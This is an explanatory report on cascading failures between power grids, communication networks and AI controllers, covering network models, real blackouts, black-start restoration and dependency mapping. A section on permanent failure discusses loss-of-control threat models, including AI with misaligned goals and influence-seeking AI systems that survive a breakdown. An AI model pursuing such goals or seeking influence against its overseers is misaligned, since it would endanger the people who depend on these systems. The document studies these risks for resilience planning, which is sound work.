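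## Models of cascades between networks that need each other

An electricity grid and the AI that helps to run it can depend on each other, because the data centres behind the AI run on grid power. A failure in either can then spread to the other and back, making the original failure worse. Researchers have modelled such loops for more than fifteen years, mostly using power grids and the communication networks that help to control them. They disagree about whether connecting two networks makes large failures more likely, and the answer depends largely on what a power station does when it loses contact with its control room.

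### Two networks with paired nodes

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues built the best-known model in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009). It has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. The nodes in A might be power stations, and those in B the computers that control them. Within each network, links join the nodes at random, and each node has d links on average. Every node in A also has a partner in B, and neither can work without the other.

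A node must also belong to its own network's main cluster, which is the largest group of nodes still joined by working links. This stands for the idea that a power station or computer cut off from the rest of its network is no use. The cascade runs in rounds:

1. Random damage destroys some nodes in A, and their partners in B stop.
2. The gaps cut other nodes off from A's main cluster. They stop too, and so do their partners.
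3. Because B's links join different pairs of nodes from A's, these losses break B up in new places. Nodes outside B's main cluster stop, along with their partners in A.
4. The rounds continue until one causes no further loss or no main cluster is left.

Let p be the share of nodes left after the initial damage and P the share still working at the end. In a large random network, a node has no link to the main cluster with probability e^(−dP). To keep working, a node has to escape the initial damage and have a link to the main cluster in A, and its partner needs one in B, so

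P = p(1 − e^(−dP))²

The formula for a network on its own is the same but without the square. With four links per node, the two cases compare as follows.

| Nodes destroyed at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in a coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and loses its main cluster only when p falls to 1/d, here after losing 75% of its nodes. The coupled pair collapses at p = 2.455/d, after losing about 39%. Just above that point, 31% of all nodes could still work. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) treats this abrupt collapse as the main sign of vulnerability in coupled networks.

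The collapse can slow down so much that someone watching would probably think it was dying out. If the initial damage destroys 40% of the nodes, the share still working falls from 60% to 53%, 43%, 39% and 36% in the first four rounds. The losses keep shrinking until the eighth round, when only 1.4% of the nodes fail. They then grow again, and no working nodes are left after the fifteenth round.

Coupling also reverses the effect of hubs, which are nodes with very many links, on how well a network survives random damage. A single network with a few hubs and many poorly connected nodes survives better than one in which every node has a similar number of links, but Buldyrev and colleagues found that the uneven networks are more fragile when coupled. In a coupled pair, a hub stops when its partner in the other network does, and that partner may be poorly connected.

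All of this assumes that every node stops as soon as its partner does. Suppose instead that only a share q of the pairs need each other, because the other nodes have a good fallback, and that the initial damage destroys both nodes of a pair. The formula becomes

P = p(1 − e^(−dP))(1 − qe^(−dP))

With four links per node and q at one half, the networks collapse suddenly once 54% of the nodes are lost. If q is one third or less, they shrink gradually instead, as a single network does. In the model, a fallback at two sites out of three would therefore prevent the sudden collapse.

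### The Italian blackout of 2003

The version of the model that Nature published in 2010 used the blackout of 28 September 2003, when almost all of Italy lost power, as its illustration. In that account, power stations shut down, which stopped computers in the communication network, and this shut down more power stations.

The official investigation describes a different sequence. The times below come from UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004). UCTE was then the association of grid operators in continental Europe.

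| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:01 | A Swiss line that helps to supply Italy arcs to a tree and trips, which overloads a neighbouring line |
| 03:11 | The Swiss control centre phones Rome to ask for a cut in imports |
| 03:21 | Italy has reduced its imports by about 300 MW |
| 03:25 | The overloaded line sags, arcs to a tree and trips, and the other lines into Italy disconnect within about 12 seconds |
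| 03:28 | The Italian grid collapses |
| 06:31 | The national control centre loses its data from Florence and northern Rome |
| 08:50 | It also loses its data from Naples and Palermo |
| 13:17 | The last of these data return |

Italy had been importing about a quarter of its electricity. Its automatic defences switched off pumps and disconnected customers, but the voltage in the north had dropped so far during the separation that power stations were also tripping. Of 50 large thermal units, 21 tripped before the frequency fell to 47.5 Hz, the point at which the rest disconnect to prevent damage. The main reasons UCTE gives for the trips include failed boilers, hot exhaust gases and low frequency, but not the loss of a communication link.

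The communication network failed three hours after the collapse, during the restoration. The data that Rome lost had travelled over a telecoms company's network, and the timing fits batteries running down. Staff had to go to some substations and switch equipment by hand, following instructions given by phone. UCTE writes that the first data loss didn't add much to the restoration time, but that the later one complicated the work in the centre and south. The loss of power therefore probably did bring down communications, which then hindered the return of power, but this loop didn't contribute to the collapse itself.

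A failure of communication between people did come before the collapse. The overloaded line could safely carry its load for about 15 minutes, and the Swiss operators spent the first ten trying to reconnect the line that had tripped. Under their checklist, they were to ask Italy to stop its pumps, which were using about 3,500 MW. According to UCTE, Rome could have stopped them in about five minutes, and this would have been enough. The Swiss instead asked for a 300 MW cut in imports. They say they also told Rome about the tripped line. Rome says they mentioned only the imports, and UCTE had no recording of the call.

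### Why a map of connections can mislead

Most of Italy had also separated from its neighbours in May 1993, after a similar series of line trips, but the automatic defences worked and the frequency settled at about 48.8 Hz. UCTE attributes the different outcome in 2003 to unstable voltages. A topological model includes only the network's connections, not its voltages, so it would be unlikely to predict a blackout in one case and not in the other.

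The two south-eastern United States grids in a later study also show how much real grids differ from Buldyrev and colleagues' random networks. The grids average 2.40 and 2.91 links per node. According to the formula, a fully coupled pair of networks with 2.40 links per node couldn't work even without damage, and a pair with 2.91 would collapse after losing 16% of its nodes. Real grids do better because engineers choose where the lines go, and because few parts stop as soon as they lose a control link.

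Many topological models also wrongly assume that power spreads from neighbour to neighbour. When a line trips, its power moves to every other path between the same places, and each path's share depends on its resistance to alternating current. Suppose three routes carry 600, 200 and 100 MW. If the largest one trips, the loads on the other two triple to 600 and 300 MW, even if one of them runs through a different region. In the 1996 blackout in the western United States, many lines that failed one after another were hundreds of miles apart.

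Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared a measure of damage based only on a grid's connections with the size of simulated blackouts. They removed up to ten nodes at a time from models of 40 areas of the eastern US grid. For each removal, they calculated the share of generators that an average node could no longer reach. They then simulated the power flows, let overloaded lines trip and recorded the size of the blackout.

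The two measures showed similar trends when averaged over many runs but agreed poorly in single runs. Their correlation across single runs was 0.477, where 1 is perfect agreement, and only 0.21 when the removed nodes were chosen at random. Many disturbances that cut off less than a tenth of the generators caused very large blackouts. Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least.

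This last result contradicts the claim in an earlier topological study that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could do disproportionate damage. That study had attracted attention from governments and the press, and a grid operator who relied on it would have protected the wrong substations. But Hines and colleagues didn't test Buldyrev and colleagues' model, and their own simulation of power flows is also simplified.

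### Links that help

In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, the links between the two networks can only do harm. But engineers usually connect networks because each gains something from the other, such as spare power or better control.

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models load on two linked networks as grains of sand that land on random nodes. A node with more grains than it can hold topples and passes one to each of its neighbours, which may topple in turn. A few grains disappear on the way, so every cascade eventually ends. Links between the networks let a node send some of its load to the other network.

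When the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from 0.05% to 7.5%, the chance of a cascade that toppled more than half of a network fell by about 70%. With more links than that, the chance rose again because cascades could spread more easily from the other network. The extra links also let the whole system hold more sand, so the largest cascades across both networks grew. An operator who adds links until its own risk is lowest may therefore increase the risk of a failure that affects everyone. If the networks differ in size or load, the best number of links for one is also not the best for the other.

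These links resemble the failover between AI suppliers, which can also pass on an overload, more than they resemble a controller's need for power.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, simulated links that carry control signals between a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid and a communication network of nearly the same shape. Once a minute, a control centre collects readings from every node it can reach and calculates the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve the overloaded lines. The researchers varied the share of grid nodes with a communication link and tried three assumptions about what happens in a failure.

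| Assumption | Effect of a power failure on communications | Effect of a communication failure on power | Effect of adding links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | None, because batteries always work | The site loses central control but keeps running | Fewer large blackouts |
| Intermediate | The more power a site loses, the more likely its link is to fail | The site loses central control but keeps running | Fewer large blackouts |
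| Vulnerable | Same as in the intermediate case | Generation and demand at the site trip immediately | More large blackouts |

Korkali and colleagues also ran Buldyrev and colleagues' model on the same networks, and extra links always did harm in that model too. The effect of coupling depended on whether a site that lost its link stopped or kept working. They call the vulnerable case, in which the site stops, extreme and unrealistic. Grid operators generally use their own communication networks with batteries, and the basic controls that balance supply and demand respond to the local frequency without any network. Korkali and colleagues also point out that communication failures were reported to have lengthened the Italian blackout, which is different from spreading it.

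Their results may overstate how well the control centre works, because its calculations use the same equations as the simulated grid, whereas a real control centre can misjudge what its actions will do. Unlike Brummitt and colleagues, they found no intermediate amount of coupling that worked best, but the links in their model carry information and don't give power from overloaded lines another route.

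### Partial losses and the input-output model

Most outages leave a service reduced, not dead. The inoperability input-output model, which Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang published in 2001, handles this by giving each sector a score between 0 for normal service and 1 for none. They adapted it from Wassily Leontief's model of how industries buy from one another. Its equation is

x = Ax + c

Here x lists each sector's final loss, and c lists the direct damage. Each entry of the matrix A is the loss that one sector would suffer if another failed completely. Solving for x gives x = (I − A)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix.

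Take three sectors, and suppose a storm removes 20% of the power supply. A complete power failure would cost the mobile network 60% of its service and the waterworks 50%. A complete mobile failure would cost the waterworks 20%. It would cost the grid 10% if people run it mostly by hand, or 80% if its controllers need the mobile network all the time. In the first of these cases,

power loss = 0.2 + 0.1 × mobile loss

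mobile loss = 0.6 × power loss

so the power loss is 0.2 / (1 − 0.06), or 21%.

| Final loss of service | Grid hardly needs the mobile network | Grid needs it all the time |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 21% | 38% |
| Mobile network | 13% | 23% |
| Waterworks | 13% | 24% |

The storm does the same direct damage in both columns, but the power loss nearly doubles because 48% of any loss now returns to the grid after passing through the mobile network, compared with 6% before. The calculation is the same as for the voltage loop behind the Iberian blackout, except that the product of the two dependencies replaces k times the slope.

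The model is easy to calculate and covers partial losses, but it assumes that losses are always proportional to damage, so it can't produce a sudden collapse. It also leaves out time, so it can't show that a mobile mast with a four-hour battery keeps working through a three-hour power cut. Analysts often estimate the table A from payments between industries, which can be a poor guide to how much those industries need each other. A waterworks may spend very little on mobile data and still be unable to run its AI without it.

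### Simulating the parts

Simulations can include thresholds and delays by following individual pieces of equipment or organisations. Three approaches are common, and many studies combine them.

| Approach | How it finds the next failure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-based | Recalculates the flow of power or water after each loss and removes what is overloaded | Leaves out most human decisions and needs detailed data |
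| Agent-based | Gives each operator, repair crew or controller its own behaviour and lets them respond to one another | Depends on many assumptions about behaviour that are hard to check |
| Rule-based | Applies statements about what each part needs until nothing more changes | Ignores quantities such as load and voltage |

Hines and colleagues' simulation is flow-based, and Korkali and colleagues added a control centre that acts on the flows. An agent-based model would suit a traffic jam behind stopped taxis, because each driver's choice of route affects other drivers.

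The implicative interdependency model links many rules about when parts of interdependent networks work. For example, a waterworks' AI might run if the plant has power and can reach either of two model hosts. In *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation*, Ganbold, Webster and Roy (2026) used a version in which each part is working, degraded or failed. They wanted their simulated cascades to start from realistic damage, whereas earlier studies had often removed nodes at random.

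The researchers used nearly 1.4 million records of US power outages from 2015 to 2023. They counted the years in which each county was among the worst-hit tenth, then grouped the counties that were often in that tenth into 21 regions. They turned each region into a scenario on a standard test grid with 118 nodes and a communication network. Scenarios for larger regions started with more damaged nodes, up to ten. In scenarios for regions with more severe outages, these nodes started as failed instead of degraded. The researchers ran each scenario 30 times with different starting nodes.

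Communication equipment failed at about 2.5 times the rate of power nodes in the scenarios with the greatest impact. This fits the order of events in Italy, where communications suffered after the grid did, but it results partly from the simulation's rules about which equipment depends on which. The study also ranked the nodes most worth protecting. Twelve of its top 15 were also in the top 15 of a ranking based on connections alone, but only two held the same position in both.

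Three regions accounted for 54.4% of the total impact, which was weighted by how often their counties were badly hit. But these regions started with 20 of the 41 damaged nodes across all scenarios, so the weighting and the starting damage alone would give them about half of the impact. Ganbold and colleagues warn that the test grid doesn't represent the actual equipment in any region and that their results aren't predictions for a specific utility. The model also contains no AI controllers.

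### What incident records show

These models can be checked against records of real failures. Researchers in the Netherlands kept a database of serious infrastructure failures around the world, compiled daily from news reports. In *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe*, Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2009) used more than 2,375 incidents to look for patterns in European failures. They found that fewer sectors set off cascades than many models suggest, and that news reports hardly ever described cascades between sectors that needed each other. They reported the same pattern in *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (2010), when the database had grown to more than 4,500 events.

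van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2011), in *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*, analysed the same kind of data. Failures that crossed from one sector to another were not rare. But they followed a small number of one-way paths, nearly all involving energy or telecommunications, and most stopped quickly. The researchers concluded that this weakened the case for more intrusive public oversight of infrastructure.

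This mostly supports the critics of the simple models. If cascades regularly passed back and forth between power and communications, as they do in Buldyrev and colleagues' model, more of them should have appeared in the news. The records are also consistent with the city example, in which most failures start in electricity or the mobile network and spread to services that aren't needed to generate power.

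But a journalist can easily report that a power cut disabled the telephones and miss that the loss of telephones then slowed the repairs. In Italy, it took an official investigation to establish when the control centre lost its data. A few years of news reports also provide little evidence about very rare events. And these incidents all date from before mid-2009, when grid operators were not using hosted AI models, so the records can't show whether new two-way paths have formed since.

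### Adding AI controllers to the models

The models above lack several things needed to model AI controllers that run a grid and draw their power from it, including a controller that keeps acting on bad data. Korkali and colleagues' control centre ignores any node it can't reach, and Ganbold and colleagues' equipment can be degraded or failed but not wrong. A learned controller that receives frozen readings may keep sending commands that suited the grid ten minutes ago. The links between the controller and the grid could then do more harm than having no control centre, even if no site stops when it loses contact.

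The model also has to let nodes share a partner. Buldyrev and colleagues gave each node its own, but many substations might rent their controllers from the same host. Suppose there are 1,000 substations with four links each, and each stops when its host does, as in the vulnerable case. Each host serves an equal number of randomly placed substations and is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. How often the initial loss reaches the 39% needed for a collapse then depends strongly on the number of hosts.

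| Number of hosts | Hosts that have to fail | Time per year with that many down |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 387 | Practically none |
| 10 | 4 | About a minute |
| 5 | 2 | 8.6 hours |
| 2 | 1 | 174 hours |

Few engineers would build a grid that stopped working when its AI did, so these times are far too pessimistic for real substations. But they show that the number of separate hosts can matter more than how reliable each one is.

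The model would also have to include data centres as electricity customers. A failed node in Buldyrev and colleagues' networks disappears, but when the data centres in Virginia switched to their own power, the sudden drop in demand raised the grid's voltage. The data centres kept computing, so a grid controller hosted in one of them could have kept working while its host disturbed the grid. In a longer outage, their batteries and generators would run out one by one. The model would therefore have to follow changes over both seconds and hours in the same run. Italy's blackout involved both fast and slow failures, since the grid collapsed within three minutes and its control centre lost data three hours later.

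Other controllers may respond to the same readings in the same way, so the model should run copies of the actual software rather than draw each site's response at random. The model also has to include what the AI does well. Korkali and colleagues mainly criticised the topological models for leaving out the control centre's ability to stop a cascade, and a model that included only the ways AI can fail would repeat that mistake.

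A researcher could start with their published code, replace the simulated control centre with a learned controller trained on normal days, and put that controller in a data centre that the simulated grid supplies. The researcher could then repeat the 1,000 random disturbances that they ran for each case, run them again with a tenth of the readings frozen, and run them a third time with every site on its local fallback. The results would show whether the AI still prevents more blackouts than it causes when the systems it depends on are failing.

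## Restarting systems that depend on one another

Most cascade models stop when nothing more fails, so they leave out how long the failed parts stay down. This duration can matter more than the number of failures, because essential services keep stocks that let them run through a short interruption. A hospital generator might have fuel for two days, and a water tower might hold enough water for half a day. Each stock that runs out adds a new kind of harm, and a shortage of diesel also slows repairs. An outage that does little damage in four hours could therefore be a disaster if the same equipment stays down for four weeks.

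### How a dead grid starts again

Large power stations usually need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, and they take it from the grid. After a total blackout, operators need a black start, which begins with stations that can start without outside power, as an electricity industry spokesperson told Euronews (2025). Hydroelectric plants suit the job, since a battery or small diesel generator can open the gates and falling water does the rest. The restart then goes roughly as follows:

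1. Staff start the station and connect a nearby line.
2. They add a few customers at a time, forming an "island" that runs separately from the rest of the grid.
3. The island supplies a larger station that couldn't start by itself, and grows.
4. Operators bring two islands to the same frequency and voltage, line up their alternating currents and join them.

Operators add customers slowly because a small island has little stored energy in its spinning machines. When they connect an extra load of ΔP, the frequency at first falls at a rate of

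50 × ΔP / (2HS) hertz per second

Here S is the capacity of the running generators, and H is how many seconds their stored energy could supply that capacity. If H is 4 seconds in a 100 MW island, connecting 50 MW of demand at once makes the frequency fall by 3.1 Hz per second. Without a quick response, it would fall in less than a second to 47.5 Hz, where many power stations disconnect. Connecting 5 MW makes it fall by only 0.3 Hz per second. Customers may also draw more than usual at first, because all their fridges and heaters start together.

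Every step requires people to be able to talk to one another, because control rooms have to tell power stations and local grid companies when to connect. Substations need charged batteries to move their switches, and if a battery is flat, someone has to drive to the substation through streets where the traffic signals are out. Backup generators need diesel from depots whose pumps may need electricity.

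When these supplies are running down, a short delay in starting work can cause a much longer delay in finishing it. Suppose operators have 60 substations to switch. They can switch 12 an hour remotely, or crews can switch four an hour by hand, and the batteries that power remote switching last four hours. If work begins at once, operators switch 48 remotely and crews switch the other 12 by hand, finishing at hour seven. If the first power station fails to start and work begins three hours late, operators have time to switch only 12 remotely, and crews need another 12 hours for the rest. The work then finishes at hour 16, nine hours later than it would have without the delay. Reconnecting communication sites early would reduce the lost time by recharging their batteries.

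### Spain and Portugal in 2025

Spain and Portugal restarted their grids differently after the 2025 Iberian blackout, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a set of slides from ENTSO-E's expert panel. Spain first drew power from France and Morocco, then used black-start plants as well. Portugal's grid connects only to Spain's, so Portugal had to start alone with two plants and used its Spanish links later.

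Portugal's two plants, the hydroelectric Castelo de Bode and the gas-fired Tapada do Outeiro, had contracts to provide black starts, and operators first added customers in steps of about 5 MW, according to INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*. The grid operator REN supplied the areas around the plants first. It said in *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025) that it was preparing to give priority to reconnecting hospitals, security forces, airports and transport.

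| Spanish time | Progress |
|---|---|
| 12:33 p.m. | The blackout begins |
| 3:30 p.m. | Eight islands are running in Spain |
| 10:00 p.m. | 421 of Spain's 680 substations are back, and the grid meets 43% of expected demand |
| 12:22 a.m. | Portugal's transmission grid is complete again |
| 4:00 a.m. | Spain's transmission grid is complete again |

Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* gives the 10 p.m. figures, and the trade site Power Peak Digest gives the later times and the number of islands. The restarts thus took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. According to pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout*, the panel credited thorough restoration procedures, fallback strategies and the commitment of everyone involved.

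However, some black-start units failed to start, and several local grid operators and large customers had communication problems, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. Certain lines also tripped repeatedly, according to Power Peak Digest. In ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026), Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, called the recovery "quite rapid" but recommended more black-start tests and telecommunications that keep working for at least 24 hours.

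Portugal's public mobile networks fell well short of lasting 24 hours. *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) used signal data from phones to estimate how many customers couldn't connect to any network.

| Portuguese network | Customers without service at the worst point |
|---|---|
| MEO | Just over 16% |
| NOS | Nearly 30% |
| Vodafone | Almost 70%, about eight hours into the blackout |
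| DIGI | More than 90%, within four hours |

All four companies switched off power-hungry 5G equipment to save their batteries, while customers who had lost their home internet moved onto the mobile networks. Kehoe attributes much of the difference between companies to how many sites had backup power and how long it lasted. Vodafone's service returned as the grid did. DIGI's was still badly disrupted after more than a day, probably because central equipment in Lisbon had failed too, so longer-lasting batteries at the masts might not have helped. An AI controller that relied on DIGI could have been cut off for twice as long as Portugal's grid took to restart.

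### Facebook's outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021 Facebook lost the network that links its data centres, and with it most of the tools for repairing that network. The company's *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (2021) explains that an engineer ran a routine maintenance command that was meant only to measure spare capacity but disconnected every data centre. A bug in a checking program kept it from blocking the command.

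A fallback then made the outage worse. Facebook's address servers, which give other computers the addresses of its services, stop advertising themselves if they can't reach the data centres. This makes sense when one site has a fault, because users can go to another. That day the servers at every site lost contact with the data centres and stopped advertising themselves, so nobody could find them even though they were still running.

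Engineers couldn't log in remotely by the normal route or through the separate emergency network. Many of their internal tools for investigating outages also needed the missing addresses. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where strong physical security slowed them down. Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage* reports that the card-key system had stopped working too. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

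When Facebook reconnected its network, power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded the electrical equipment or caused new crashes. Facebook had practised for this in "storm" drills, in which staff take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Although its staff had never rehearsed losing the whole network, they brought the services back in a controlled way without another widespread failure.

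Facebook's account involves no learned models. The repair depended on engineers who understood the equipment and could travel to it, in places where the electricity, phones and roads still worked. If those had failed too, the outage would have lasted longer.

### When AI runs both the process and its repair

Suppose one AI system controls the chemical dosing of a town's water, and a second diagnoses faults and tells staff how to fix them. If both run on the same remote computers, an outage there disables both at once, much as Facebook's 2021 outage disabled tools its engineers needed to end it. Staff then have to rely on memory to fix the fault.

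Studies in other fields have measured how such skills fade. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

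An earlier experiment suggests that some skills last better than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position, choosing the next step and recognising failed instruments. If this carries over to waterworks, an operator might still know how to turn the valve but misjudge the dose. Neither study tested waterworks or grid staff.

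Staffing matters more as an outage gets longer. Suppose that running K-water's Hwaseong plant by hand took six people around the clock, or 126 eight-hour shifts a week. The plant's staff of 25 would each work about five shifts a week, which they could keep up if all of them knew the work. If the plant had cut its staff to 12, each would have to work more than ten. It might then get through the first night but fail in the second week.

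Data centres that host models also need power during a black start, when other loads need it too. Fully reconnecting a data centre the size of Colossus 1, which uses 300 MW, would take 60 steps of 5 MW. If grid operators needed a model hosted there to plan the restart, they would first have to supply power to at least part of the site.

A learned controller that has just restarted may face conditions absent from its training data. Connecting 50 MW of load makes the frequency fall 250 times faster in the 100 MW island above than in a 25,000 MW grid with the same H. A controller trained on the large grid, where 50 MW hardly affects the frequency, could shut the island down again by connecting that much at once. At the waterworks, chlorine will have decayed in water that stood in the pipes, and customers may all draw water at once. The controller may also base its predictions on readings from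 the past few hours, which will be missing or false.

AI could also make restarts faster. A model on a laptop could check a switching plan for mistakes or suggest which customers to connect next. The language models in Subrahmanyam and Choudhary's power-restoration test performed unevenly, so such help would best suit a dispatcher who can recognise a bad plan. That kind of judgement seems to fade without practice.

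### Whether such a failure could be permanent

People can restart a group of failed systems if they can find an order in which each system needs only what is already working or still in stock. No such order exists if the remaining systems form a loop in which each needs another to start first. A black-start power station can break such a loop because it needs no electricity from the other systems to start. The argument that a failure could be permanent is that society could gradually lose every means of breaking these loops.

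Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe society as being in a "state of vulnerability" when an AI system has, or could obtain, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. They identify two triggers, misaligned goals and "pure malfunction", in which the system stops working as intended. They expect economic and strategic pressure to bring society to this state, because AI becomes more useful as people give it more access and more important work.

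Stix and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that a society in this state would avoid a loss of control forever, since nobody could prove in advance that a system will never malfunction. They give no probabilities, but if the risk stayed at 1% a year, the chance of at least one loss of control in a century would be 63%. If the risk started at 1% a year and halved every ten years, the chance would never rise above about 18%. They think that strong safeguards could continue to hold off a loss of control.

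A society in a state of vulnerability may still be able to recover. Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into "bounded" events, which people can contain at great cost, and "strict" ones, which are permanent, such as human extinction. A long failure of power and water after a malfunction would be bounded if people could eventually end it. The chart of 12 scenarios in their paper can't be used to determine which failures would last, because it uses economic cost as a stand-in for both severity and persistence.

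For a failure to be permanent, several other conditions would have to hold. AI would have to take over repair as well as daily operation, and people would have to lose the skills, spare parts and written procedures for doing without it. The failure would then have to stop both the AI and the systems it needs in order to restart. Stocks of food, fuel and clean water would also have to run out before people could relearn enough to begin again. In Christiano's scenario, the obstacle to recovery is different because AI systems that seek influence would remain after the breakdown.

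*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that widespread failure doesn't establish any of these later steps. It accepts that shared components could make many services fail together, and that a communications failure could delay its own repair. Society might even keep its equipment and experts but be unable to organise them. But a collapse that lasts for generations can still be recoverable, and failure to recover by a given date doesn't show that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent has to explain why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed. Recovery also doesn't require people to rebuild today's institutions or technology, so a society that had lost its AI for good could still recover.

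They separate the two questions with a formula:

P(catastrophe and permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against judging safety by Q alone, where Q is the chance of avoiding permanent loss if a catastrophe happens. Suppose the chance of a recoverable catastrophe is 9% and the chance of a permanent one is 1%, so Q is 90%. If better safeguards cut these chances to 2% and 0.5%, Q falls to 80% even though the risk of permanent loss has halved.

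The analysis is conceptual and gives no estimate of Q, so it doesn't show that recovery is likely. But it places the burden of proof correctly, and evidence from real restarts supports it. A worldwide blackout would rule out Spain's method, because no working neighbour could supply the first power. Portugal's method would remain available wherever people could still operate a black-start plant. For now, a restart that never succeeds seems a much less plausible danger than one that takes longer than the stocks last, which could still kill a great many people.

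### Preparing for a restart

Dividing a grid into islands gives operators several chances to restart it. Suppose there are eight black-start stations and each has a 20% chance of failing to start. If the failures are independent, all eight fail about once in 390,000 attempts. If a tenth of each station's failures come from a shared cause, such as the same faulty control software, all eight fail about once in 50 attempts. An island also can't run alone if its controller needs a hosted model. It needs a local controller, possibly a much simpler one, that can balance supply and demand without outside data.

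Drills show whether the islands work. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that ENTSO-E's panel recommends black-start tests, preferably every three years or after a major event. Where possible, the panel wants the tests to cover how equipment behaves in an island. Staff at plants run by AI would also have to practise without it. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that they should practise diagnosing faults and deciding what to do, as well as operating the equipment. A company with many plants could test them one at a time, so that a mistake affects only one town. It would also need an occasional tabletop exercise in which every plant loses its AI, to find out how many plan to call the same engineers.

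Staff also need copies of models, software, maps and procedures that open without a network, some of them on paper. The copies have to match the current equipment, and staff have to be able to log in when the identity service is down. The copies are a security risk because someone who steals them may be able to misuse them. After its outage, Facebook said that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery. That tradeoff is easier to defend for a social network than for a waterworks, where a few extra hours could empty the tanks.

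Communications have to come near the top of the restart order, before their batteries run out, and so do the fuel depots that supply everyone else's generators. The order should also cover the AI controllers. Each controller could restart on fixed settings and take over only after its readings had been normal for some time. Pauses between controllers would help keep them from all reacting to the same surge. Every owner will have a reason to go first, so the owners need to agree on the order while their phones still work.

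## How the coupling could be mapped

The owners of a city's controllers can agree on a restart order only if they know which systems need which. An engineer could work this out in six steps:

1. List every AI controller in the area, with its owner and the process it runs.
2. List what each one needs at every layer, such as power, a data link, satellite time, a cloud region, a sign-in service, a model and an update channel. Then ask each supplier what it needs in turn.
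3. Record how long the controller can run without each item, and what its fallback needs.
4. Give each support a single name, so that a data centre which two owners describe differently appears only once.
5. Join the lists into a graph, with an arrow from each controller to everything it needs.
6. Search the graph for the smallest sets of supports whose loss would stop a given share of the controllers.

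The second step could continue indefinitely, so the engineer needs a stopping rule, such as ending a chain when it reaches something the whole region uses. An arrow can stand for any of the four kinds of link (physical, cyber, geographic or logical). Each model version also needs its own entry, because two plants with copies of one model can make the same errors even if nothing connects them. If a controller has two suppliers and needs only one, the graph has to record that. Otherwise the search will treat the loss of either supplier as enough to stop the controller.

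### A map of six controllers

The invented city has six AI controllers, which together use three model vendors (A, B and C), two clouds and one mobile network. The times are assumptions.

| Controller | Vendor | Cloud | How long it copes without the mobile network | What it needs after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | A | 1 | No time | A remote worker |
| Traffic signals | A | 1 | Indefinitely, on a fixed timetable | Nothing |
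| Waterworks | B | 1 | 1 hour | An engineer on site |
| Sewage pumps | B | 1 | 3 hours | An engineer on site |
| District heating | C | 1 | 6 hours | An engineer on site |
| Bus charging | C | 2 | 10 hours | Depot staff |

A simple measure of diversity is the effective number of suppliers. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of controllers that use each supplier, it is

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

The sum in the brackets is the chance that two random draws from the list pick controllers with the same supplier. Economists use the same sum to measure market concentration.

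| Layer | Shares | Sum of squares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Cloud | 5/6, 1/6 | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| Mobile network | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The controllers all depend on the same mobile network, and their cloud providers are much less varied than their AI vendors. An official who asked each owner only where it bought its AI would find three vendors with equal shares and might not look further.

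In the search for the smallest sets, a controller counts as stopped if its AI can no longer steer the process, even if a fallback takes over. Losing either the mobile network or cloud 1 is enough to stop at least half of the controllers. If both keep working, it takes two failures, either of any two vendors or of cloud 2 and vendor A or B. Only the loss of the mobile network can stop all six controllers by itself. Moving two controllers from cloud 1 to cloud 2 would raise the effective number of clouds to 2, but losing either cloud could then stop half of the city's controllers.

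The last two columns of the first table show that the coupling also depends on how long an outage lasts. Half an hour after the mobile network fails, only the delivery vehicles are in trouble. After seven hours, the waterworks, the sewage pumps and the heating all need an engineer. If the three owners use the same contractor, the contractor is a shared support and belongs on the map. If they reach the contractor by mobile phone, their fallback for a network failure also depends on the network.

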